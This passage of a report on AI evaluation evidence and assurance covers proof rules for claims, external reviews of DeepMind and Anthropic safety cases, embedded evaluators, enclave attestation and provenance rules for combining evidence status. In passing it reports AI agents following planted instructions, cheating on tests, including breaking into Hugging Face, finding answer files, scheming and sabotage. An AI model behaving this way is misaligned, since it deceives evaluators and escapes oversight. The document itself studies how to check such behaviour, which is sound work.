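- **The proof status** is "PROVEN" or "UNPROVEN", and it belongs to the claim, not to the evidence.

A claim is proven only if code or an identified person decided it and the claim cites precisely located evidence of the agent's behaviour. If a test observes something narrower than the predicate, the observation also has to recur in every re-test. A jury's verdict never counts as proof, even if unanimous.

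Bousetouane's main example, a test of a credit-underwriting agent that produced 243 claims, shows why this strict rule is reasonable. The jury decided 184 of the claims, but 49 of those decisions, more than a quarter, cited no admissible evidence. In 43 cases the jurors relied only on quotations that the software couldn't find in the source material, and in the other six they relied only on the user's message. These 49 decisions were therefore unusable, and the software recorded them as faults in the evaluation instead of failures by the agent.

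The credit agent and an exam-grading agent in another test both got a readiness score of 49. In both tests, code detected that the agent had followed a planted instruction. The credit agent did so again in all five re-tests, so the failure counted as proven and the software recommended blocking release. The exam agent didn't do so again in any of its five re-tests, so the software referred the decision to a person. A reader who saw only the scores would have had no reason to expect different recommendations.

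However, the re-test rule makes a real but intermittent failure less likely to count as proven the more it is tested, because the failure must recur in every re-test. Suppose an agent follows planted instructions 80% of the time. The chance that the failure counts as proven is 80% with one re-test, but only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, with five. Zero recurrences in five re-tests is also weak reassurance, because an agent that fails 20% of the time would get that result about a third of the time. Bousetouane limits this problem by keeping the original failure on record whatever happens in the re-tests, and a person still has to review it.

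Some failures are hard to prove with code. An AI jury might be the only practical way to detect that a medical agent has invented a clinical fact. In a healthcare test, the jury produced 30 of the 34 findings. None of the 34 was proven, so the software again requested human review.

Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which maintains the specification and built the harness behind these three examples. The software can check that a decision follows from the recorded claims and evidence, but not that the run was real or that a "proven" claim is true, so users would still need reliable provenance.

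### Safety-case templates start with trusted evidence

A safety-case template helps an author arrange claims, arguments and evidence, but it generally leaves checking the evidence to someone else. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a system is judged acceptable because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. Comparing the two numbers is easy, but it is harder to decide whether the tests behind the 0.18 can support a claim about risk, and the example assumes they can.

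Lee and colleagues want evidence to be independent, recent, reproducible and representative, with good coverage, and they want authors to state their criteria. In their review of 112 studies, they found that many safety cases don't do this. But their list of qualities has no scale or minimum, so an author could describe a log's quality in detail without noticing that the log lacks the one item the claim needs.

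The two proposals could fill that gap. If a developer offered the deletion log as evidence that the agent stayed within its permissions, Solozobov's measure would show that three of the four permission items were missing. If the developer then added an AI judge's opinion that the deletions looked authorised, Bousetouane's rule would prevent that opinion from counting as proof.

### The cost of judging every pair

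Judging each result against every claim it supports can add a lot of work for reviewers. A risk report with 200 results and 50 claims has 10,000 possible pairs. Most of them are irrelevant, but if each result supports three claims, reviewers have to make 600 judgements instead of 200. They also have to revisit a judgement whenever someone rewrites the claim.

Software can check whether a log contains the 26 items of evidence that Solozobov's eight properties require in total, without an AI model or a new run. People have to decide which properties a claim depends on, but they can reuse that decision for similar claims. Bousetouane's predicates work in much the same way, since each has its own evidence list.

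Standard lists also create errors. Solozobov's list for action recoverability includes the change that the action caused. An agent that only reads a file changes nothing, so a perfect log of that action scores only 0.75. A developer would need staff to spot such cases, or engineers would waste time trying to record changes that never happened.

The developer also has to keep enough detail to check later claims. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that a lack of data on individual test items makes validity problems worse. If the company in the deletion example kept only the success rate, nobody could check the permissions when a new claim required it.

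Judging each result against the claim it supports takes extra work, which is probably justified for claims that could decide a release and excessive for most others. Yucca Mountain's reviewers already had to consider the intended use of the data they qualified, so this approach is partly a stricter version of existing practice. The main difference is that approval for one claim doesn't carry over to another.

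### Whether reviewers would agree

Nobody has shown that reviewers would reach the same judgements. Solozobov's earlier pilot, from May, compared six vendors' log formats using one example of each and a single annotator. He postponed a study with two annotators and had still not completed it in July.

Solozobov's software gives the same scores to anyone who uses the same log and settings, but people could disagree about the settings. One reviewer might decide that the claim "the agent stayed within its permissions" needs only the permission record as evidence, which gives the deletion log a score of 0.25. Another might also require the policy in force at the time, and because the log contains nothing about that policy, the score would fall to zero. Solozobov wrote the lists of required evidence himself and acknowledges that nobody has validated them.

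In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn of a similar problem with people's estimates of how likely a claim is to be true, because outsiders can't reproduce these subjective judgments. They propose having AI models act as the experts. This might make the estimates more consistent, but models can share a mistake, and the invented quotations in Bousetouane's example are a reason for caution.

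An agreement study would take fairly little effort. Two reviewers could independently judge the same few hundred pairs of results and claims. The researchers would have to correct for chance agreement, because two reviewers who each accepted 90% of pairs at random would still agree 82% of the time.

### Whether a numerical cut-off has a basis

Solozobov declines to set a pass mark for his release check. A cut-off of 0.6 would have separated the two logs, which scored 0.542 and 0.667, but it would also pass a log with 11 complete fields and no scorer or monitor identity. That log would score 0.917 and still be inadequate for a claim about the monitor.

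Bousetouane's examples set a minimum readiness score of 85 in the evaluation profile, but he doesn't derive it from any level of risk. A case that scores below the minimum goes to a person, and the low score can block a release only if there is also a proven failure.

A developer could give a number a better basis by starting with the confidence needed in the whole argument and working backwards to each part. Barrett and colleagues did this for a seven-component fragment of a cyber-misuse safety case. To have 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), assuming that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues knew of no such standard for frontier AI.

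Their calculation can't supply a cut-off for Solozobov's scores, because those scores aren't probabilities. A score of 0.667 for a log doesn't mean that its claim has a 67% chance of being true. For now, a short list of required evidence for each claim is easier to defend than a minimum average score.

A developer whose log doesn't support its claim could also change the claim rather than collect better evidence. This can be honest, since Barrett and colleagues note that a weaker claim may deserve more confidence than a strong one. The company in the deletion example might instead claim that "we saw no sign that the agent exceeded its permissions". But its log doesn't record permissions, so the company could have written that sentence whatever the agent did. A reviewer should check whether the weaker claim could have turned out false, and whether the rest of the safety case still depends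 on the stronger one.

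## The case for having outsiders confer the status

A developer that can reword a claim to suit its evidence can also decide what counts as checking that evidence. Even honest staff tend to find their own reasoning convincing. On the fourth view, a developer therefore can't settle the status of its evidence by tagging it, and someone outside the company has to examine the result and say how far they would rely on it.

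### A ladder of checks

Outsiders can check a result in at least five ways. Each generally requires more from the developer than the one before.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Undefined terms, gaps in the argument, conclusions stronger than the evidence | Numbers that the developer misreported or left out |
| Reading the logs | Crashed runs, cheating, settings that differ from the report | Runs missing from the logs, abilities that the test never drew out |
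| Re-running the analysis | Wrong formulas, scoring choices that change the result | Faults in the recorded data |
| Re-running the evaluation | The wrong checkpoint, unreported settings, lucky runs | A flaw in the test that affects both runs |
| Standing access inside the company | Discarded tests, warnings from staff, problems during training and internal use | Anything the developer keeps outside the agreed scope |

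In the invented example, a reader of the risk report learns only that the model is below the threshold. An outsider with the logs would see the eight crashed runs, and one who re-ran the analysis would see how easily the employee's guess about planning could change the answer. But if the team had run the whole test twice and reported the lower score, an outsider would probably have to talk to staff to find out.

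The higher checks don't replace the lower ones. An evaluator who works inside the company for months but never reads a transcript can still miss a model that cheats.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for standing access. Outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

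### Reviewing a published safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation. DeepMind's evaluations suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

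*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of that safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft at the end. The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid adopting each other's doubts. They then checked its logic, modelled the system it seemed to describe, worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments.

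They found that DeepMind described its evaluations in detail but didn't link them to specific safety requirements or confidence targets. In established safety-critical industries, engineers set a target for acceptable risk, derive requirements from it, match each requirement to the test that shows the system meets it, and state how much statistical confidence they need. Without such requirements and targets, nobody could tell how good DeepMind's evidence had to be. A status tag wouldn't have helped, because a reviewer can't accept a result for a stated use until someone has decided what that use requires.

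DeepMind also hadn't defined severe harm in the safety case, so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release.

The reviewers disputed the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither failure required stealth, but CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

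They were less critical of the tests. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the two abilities in real use.

DeepMind expected its case to hold for "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers wanted measurable limits, partly because developers are actively trying to improve planning and other abilities that could undermine the case. They proposed reassessing it after any of these events:

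- a model update
- a jump in capability detected by continuous testing
- a change in where or how the company deploys the model
- new information about threats.

The case should also specify the model version, deployment and capability levels beyond which it no longer holds.

This review was thorough for the lowest level of verification. It took about four person-months and identified important gaps in the argument, but none of its listed steps involved rerunning the evaluations, even though DeepMind had released them publicly. Some of the missing documents may exist inside DeepMind.

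### Two reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR could check more at Anthropic because the company shared private material. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

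METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how that sentence came about. Five of the 16 had first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one hadn't answered.

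"Below 50%" was also the lowest answer available. An employee who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at zero, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low.

METR could read the survey questions but saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it couldn't check this directly. It concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, relying on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. That was a reasonable basis for a review finished in April, but the original release decision had to be made before any public use.

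A tag such as `reviewed by METR` would be true but misleading. The record needs separate fields for whether the reviewer accepted the evidence and whether it accepted the conclusion.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR could confirm that the five redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, which no public reader could have done.

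Some of the answers stayed in private correspondence. For example, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model would probably score lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. The warning appears in METR's review, but anyone who copies the score from Anthropic's documents could easily miss it.

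Anthropic's revisions to the sabotage report during the review led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. Neither review overturned Anthropic's judgement of the overall risk, so the documented benefits are better evidence and more accurate reporting, and neither review is an example of an outsider preventing an unsafe release.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both reviews. It didn't use that right, and METR hopes to limit future publication checks to redactions. A veto could leave the public with only the favourable reviews. But Anthropic let METR say that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared.

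### Assurance levels for audits

Readers need to know how deep an audit went before they can interpret a clean result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

| Level | Typical work | Can detect | Can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Private tests over weeks or a few months, with heavy reliance on company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
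| AAL-2, moderate | Months of direct checks, including repeating a sample of internal evaluations | Cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of access to all models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment, large hidden training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
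| AAL-4, very high | Several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Small hidden training runs, selective disclosure | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January it estimated that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. It describes the cost estimates as very uncertain. Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment.

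Even AAL-2 leaves a lot unchecked. If a company has misreported five of its 100 internal evaluations, an auditor who repeats ten chosen at random would miss all five about 58% of the time. Choosing the evaluations that matter most to the conclusion would help.

By these standards, METR's review of the survey looks closer to AAL-1, because METR had to accept Anthropic's summaries of the follow-ups. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. An auditor's tag would then expire under conditions much like those proposed for DeepMind's safety case.

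### Evaluators inside the companies

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies then signed a White House accord committing them to use outside auditors or evaluators. These commitments are voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

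Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Outsiders don't necessarily review every risk report, however. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but hadn't.

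OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organizations. According to ITPro, METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

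The fourth agreement concerns the validity of the tests themselves. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Critics doubt that the assessors have employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff,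 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Staff may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. An evaluator can't learn much from interviews if employees think speaking openly might get them fired.

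OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, though it can limit the evidence that Apollo publishes. In return, Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right is valuable because an honest outside tag has to include what the evaluator wasn't allowed to check.

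### Who pays, and who sees the secrets

Evaluators can depend on the companies they judge. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Smaller non-profits have fewer such ties, but they still need money and continued access, and a harsh report could endanger both.

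Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between audit and industry jobs, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose an official body to audit the auditors. These measures would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would still need funding.

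Confidentiality is a more legitimate reason to limit access than embarrassment. Model weights, dangerous test questions and security plans could all cause harm if they leaked. To reduce this risk, evaluators can work on site or on monitored devices, and a company can show the most sensitive files to only part of the team. Readers then have to take the evaluators' word for what they saw. METR made this easier in its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by stating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

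### Proving which computation ran

Cryptography can reduce how much people have to trust each other. The simplest tool is a signed record. The developer puts the run log through a hash function, H, which turns it into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key:

signature = Sign(secret key, H(log)).

Anyone with the matching public key can verify that this developer signed this exact log. Signing takes almost no effort, but a developer can just as easily sign a false log.

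A run inside protected hardware is harder to fake. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is an isolated and encrypted part of a computer that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. Their protocol works like this:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement identifying the image and the public key.
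2. The developer and the auditor each check that statement. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test code and questions in the same way.
3. The enclave decrypts everything internally and runs the test. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train on them.
4. The hardware signs a second statement that ties fingerprints of the model, code and questions to the final score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
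5. When customers later use the model through an enclave, the enclave checks that its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

The last step would catch a developer that tested one checkpoint and sold another. The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with 500 prompts per benchmark. It had to use a compressed version of the model to save memory:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on a knowledge test |
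|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model without an enclave, ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a graphics chip | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave costs about 2.2 times as much as the same processor without one. Schnabl and colleagues report that the ordinary processor, without the enclave, costs 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip, so by their prices the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. If each of the 200 runs in the invented example used 100,000 tokens, a single enclave would need about four months, and the graphics chip a little over a day. They expect a version on graphics chips with built-in protection to cut the overhead to as little as five times, but they haven't built one. At the time, that protection didn't extend across several chips, which the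 largest models need.

Users also have to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found ways to attack such enclaves. Running the test on several vendors' hardware makes the score harder to fake but gives attackers more places to steal the model or the questions.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which hides the weights but prevents the developer from swapping them later. The developer then expresses the evaluation as a huge set of equations and uses the secret weights to produce a proof that all the equations hold. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a false claim would almost certainly fail. Schnabl and colleagues say this approach is orders of magnitude slower than theirs, though they didn't measure it, so it is a distant prospect for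 long agentic tests of frontier models.

All three methods can prove facts about a record or a computation, but not that the test was good. An enclave would have certified scores on SWE-bench Verified without revealing that some of the problems were faulty. Similarly, the prototype's enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but the full model scored 7.5 points higher on the graphics chip. In a test for dangerous abilities, an authentic result could therefore make the model on sale look weaker than it is.

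A developer could also repeat a test and publish only the result it likes. If it ran the whole invented evaluation ten times, with 200 independent runs each time, the lowest score would average about 26% instead of 31%. The public log should expose this. But the protocol doesn't protect against someone who blocks communication, so a developer that controls the network might be able to keep a bad score from reaching the log.

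Secrecy also makes cheating harder to detect. The enclave releases only an overall score, so outsiders can't read the transcripts for signs of cheating, and a model that found the answer file would get a valid certificate. The auditor could write code to look for cheating inside the enclave, but would first have to guess how the model might cheat.

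## How status should pass through a calculation

An outsider's confirmation of a score does not settle the status of figures calculated from it. Most numbers in a risk report come from a calculation, and the inputs often differ in status. If a developer averages a score that an independent team has repeated with one that nobody has checked, someone has to decide how to tag the average. The four views suggest different rules for passing status through a calculation, and the choice of rule can change what readers conclude from the same data.

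### The lowest-status rule

The simplest rule gives an output the lowest status among its direct inputs:

status(output) = min(status(input 1), …, status(input n)),

where "unqualified" ranks below "qualified". An average of nine qualified results and one unqualified result is therefore unqualified.

Computer security has had a version of this rule since the 1970s. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, of the research organisation MITRE, published an integrity model for secure military computers. Existing security models dealt mainly with leaks, and Biba wanted to protect important data from sabotage and corruption. He gave every program and file an integrity level. Under his "low-water mark" policy, a program that reads a file drops to the file's level if that level is lower:

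new level of program = min(old level of program, level of file).

The program can then change only files at or below its new level. Biba proved that under this policy, information can't travel from a low-level file to a higher-level one, however many programs it passes through.

He also described alternatives, which correspond fairly well to the choices a developer has with evaluation results:

| Biba's policy | When a program reads low-level data | Counterpart for evaluation results |
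|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | The program drops to that level | A script that reads an unqualified score can write only unqualified output |
| Strict integrity | The system blocks the read | Software refuses unqualified direct inputs |
| Ring | The program may read anything but has to check it | Analysts may use any score and take responsibility for it |
| Corruption level | The program carries on, and the system records the lowest level that could have influenced each file | The output carries a warning but remains usable |

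People who mention "the Biba model" today usually mean strict integrity.

The comparison is inexact because Biba set a file's level by how much damage someone could do by sabotaging it, while a status tag records whether anyone has checked a result. His proof also assumes that the initial levels are correct. If a developer wrongly tags a score as qualified, the minimum rule will pass that mistake on to every figure computed from it.

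### Inputs used together and inputs that each suffice

Giving a conclusion the lowest status among its inputs is too strict when the conclusion has more than one sufficient basis. If two tests each show that a model can't do something, and someone has qualified only one of them, the qualified test still supports the conclusion.

A plain list of inputs can't capture this difference. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) shows this with a small database and a query that produces two rows with the same list of contributing inputs, r and s. One row can be produced from r alone, and the other from s alone. If r is reliable and s isn't, the rows deserve different statuses.

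Green and colleagues therefore record how the query used each input. They multiply inputs that it used together and add alternatives:

- row A: 2s² + rs
- row B: 2r² + rs

Row A can come about in three ways. Two of them use s twice, and the other uses r and s together.

The labels and operations in these expressions form a semiring, which means that addition and multiplication work much as they do in ordinary arithmetic, except that subtraction may not exist. For example, a(b + c) = ab + ac, and anything multiplied by 0 is 0. In provenance, 0 marks data that are absent and 1 marks data that anyone can use without restriction. To track status, a developer can replace addition with the maximum and multiplication with the minimum, a version that Green and colleagues call the fuzzy semiring.

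Suppose r is qualified and has the label 1, while s is unqualified and has the label 0.5. The 0.5 only ranks s between absent and qualified, so any other number between 0 and 1 would do. The rows then come out as follows:

- row A: max(min(0.5, 0.5), min(1, 0.5)) = 0.5, or unqualified
- row B: max(min(1, 1), min(1, 0.5)) = 1, or qualified

The 2s make no difference, because the maximum of two equal labels is the same label.

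A developer who stores these expressions can also change the labels later. Green and colleagues prove that, for this kind of query, putting new labels into a stored expression gives the same answer as rerunning the query with those labels. If someone qualifies s next month, the developer only has to update one label. A strict reader could replace 0.5 with 0 to treat every unqualified result as absent.

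The same expression can also be used to work out whether to trust a result, who may see it, and how much confidence it deserves, as Tannen (2017) does in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*. He remarks that tracking only joint use is much like keeping a log, and that assessing trust requires tracking alternatives as well.

### Totals, averages and limits

The 2007 method covers queries that match, filter and merge rows, but evaluation results usually go into totals and averages. A total depends on which inputs the reader accepts, so n inputs can produce 2ⁿ different totals, too many to list for a large data set.

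Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, solve this by keeping each value next to its own label. They write the total of three salaries as

p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15,

where ⊗ pairs a label with a value. If all three labels are 1, the total is 45. If someone rejects the last salary and sets p₃ to 0, it is 30. An average is a total divided by a count, so it works in the same way. In one of their examples, a reader with secret clearance finds that the highest salary is 30, and a reader with only confidential clearance gets 10 from the same stored expression. A strict reader and a permissive one could get different averages from one record of evaluation results in much the same way.

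Comparing a total with a limit is harder, because the answer can depend on which inputs are included. Amsterdamer and colleagues leave the comparison as an unresolved symbol until the labels have suitable values. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) resolves it by checking every non-empty subset of the inputs and recording which ones satisfy the condition. If the condition is that at least two of three inputs are present, this method gives "any two of the three". It also works for averages.

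The drawback is speed, since 20 inputs have about a million subsets and 40 have about a trillion. Sen and colleagues prove that a basic version of the problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely. They also give faster methods for some common totals and counts, and have implemented these in the database system that *ProvSQL* (2025) describes.

### A limit on severe events

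An invented example shows what these rules do to a safety conclusion. Suppose a developer estimates the number of severe events a year as

20 attempts × success rate × 0.01,

where 0.01 is the chance that a successful attempt leads to a severe event. The developer's limit is 0.008 events a year. Someone has already qualified the 20 and the 0.01, but there are two results for the success rate, and only one of them is qualified.

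| Basis for the success rate | Rate | Events a year | Under 0.008? | Status under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified result alone | 0.05 | 0.010 | No | Qualified |
| Unqualified result alone | 0.02 | 0.004 | Yes | Unqualified |
| Mean of both | 0.035 | 0.007 | Yes | Unqualified |

Without tags, a reader of the risk report sees an estimate of 0.007 and a limit of 0.008. The minimum rule improves on this by marking the 0.007 as unqualified, but the reader still can't tell that the only qualified evidence suggests the risk is above the limit.

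The pooled figure would be tagged unqualified even if the unchecked result didn't affect the verdict. For example, if the qualified result had been 0.03, the mean would give 0.005 events a year and the qualified result alone would give 0.006, both under the limit. Only recomputing the estimate without the unchecked result shows whether the verdict depends on it.

Checking each subset of the results gives the same answer. The estimate is under the limit with the unqualified result alone and with both results, but not with the qualified result alone. The condition therefore holds exactly when the unqualified result is included.

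Now suppose the developer only wants to claim that the success rate is below 0.10. Both results are below 0.10, so either would be enough by itself. The two results are now alternatives, and the maximum applies:

max(qualified, unqualified) = qualified.

The claim about the success rate is qualified but the claim about severe events is not, although both use the same two results. If the developer had averaged the results first and tagged the average, the minimum rule would have made both claims unqualified. So the developer should keep the results separate and choose the rule for each claim.

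Applying the maximum can mislead when the results disagree. If the unqualified result, u, had been 0.17, the qualified result, q, would still be below 0.10, and a careless analyst could apply the maximum and call the claim qualified. But the mean of the two would be 0.11, so the claim would hold only if q were included and u were left out. The subset method would record this, and a reviewer could then ask why the developer had left out an unfavourable result that might be an early warning.

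### Where the rules break down

With enough inputs, the minimum rule makes almost every conclusion unqualified. Suppose each direct input independently has a 95% chance of being qualified. A conclusion that needs 20 of them has about a 36% chance of being qualified. With 50 inputs the chance is about 8%, and with 100 it is below 1%. Biba anticipated this problem when he considered lowering the level of any file that a low-level program changed. He warned that careless programs would eventually reduce every program and file to the lowest level in use.

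A developer can avoid this by allowing people to qualify an output directly. For example, a reviewer could compare a predicted rate of minor incidents with the rate that later occurred, and accept the prediction method on that basis. The record should show that the output's status comes from this check, since the inputs are still unqualified. Checking only the arithmetic wouldn't be enough, because correct arithmetic on a bad input can still produce a wrong output.

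The minimum rule also does not account for how much each input affects the result. In the earlier index, the employee's guess had a weight of 20%, enough to push the index over its threshold. If the weight were 2%, changing the guess from 0 to 1 would move the index by only 0.02. The rule would mark both versions as unqualified, although the guess could easily decide the result only in the first.

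The maximum has a different weakness. It treats two results as alternatives even if the same flaw could have spoiled both. Suppose each result has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If the only possible error is a bug in a harness that both teams used, the chance is still 10%, so the second result does not reduce the risk of error.

Semirings can represent a shared harness if somebody has recorded it. Let h be the harness, and let a and b be everything else behind the two results. The provenance of the conclusion is then

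ha + hb = h(a + b).

The conclusion's status is min(h, max(a, b)), so it can't be qualified unless the harness is. A developer can treat a shared task set or grader the same way. But the method can't expose a shared flaw that nobody thought to record, such as two teams independently copying the same mistaken answer key.

### Graded scales

If the only levels are "qualified" and "unqualified", the minimum rule treats an employee's guess the same as a carefully documented test that is only waiting for a second reviewer. One remedy is a scale with more levels, which could separate these inputs. For example, NUSAP, a notation that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed for science used in policy, adds a "pedigree" to each number, which experts score on criteria such as the quality of the evidence behind it. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, rates credibility from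 0 to 4 on several factors, including the pedigree of the inputs.

A status scale with more levels still needs a rule for combining them. A score of 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as a score of 2, so an average of scores may not mean much. A 4 and a 0 have the same average as two 2s, but a conclusion that needs both inputs has much weaker support when one of them scores 0.

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), proposes rules for combining safety scores as developers assemble an AI system. In one example, a developer merges 8,000 documents that have an accuracy of 0.95 with 2,000 from a less reliable source that have an accuracy of 0.80. Zhao takes a weighted average:

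(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

That is a sensible estimate of the accuracy of the whole collection, but a poor way to combine statuses. If all the documents on one subject came from the less reliable source, a chatbot using the collection would answer questions about that subject from data with an accuracy of 0.80. For two models that vote on an answer and have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests using the minimum as a conservative choice.

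Tannen instead multiplies the confidence scores of inputs used together, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, and takes the highest score among alternatives. Multiplying penalises long chains. Ten steps each scored 0.9 give about 0.35, while the minimum rule would still give 0.9.

If the scores are probabilities, the minimum can overstate the chance that all the inputs are sound, even though it is never higher than the average. Suppose one input has a 90% chance of being sound and another has an 80% chance. The chance that both are sound is 72% if their errors are independent, and can range from 70% to 80% depending on how the errors are related. The minimum rule gives 80%, the highest possible value. This doesn't matter for yes-or-no tags, but a developer who uses numerical grades shouldn't assume that the lowest grade is a safe estimate for the whole calculation.

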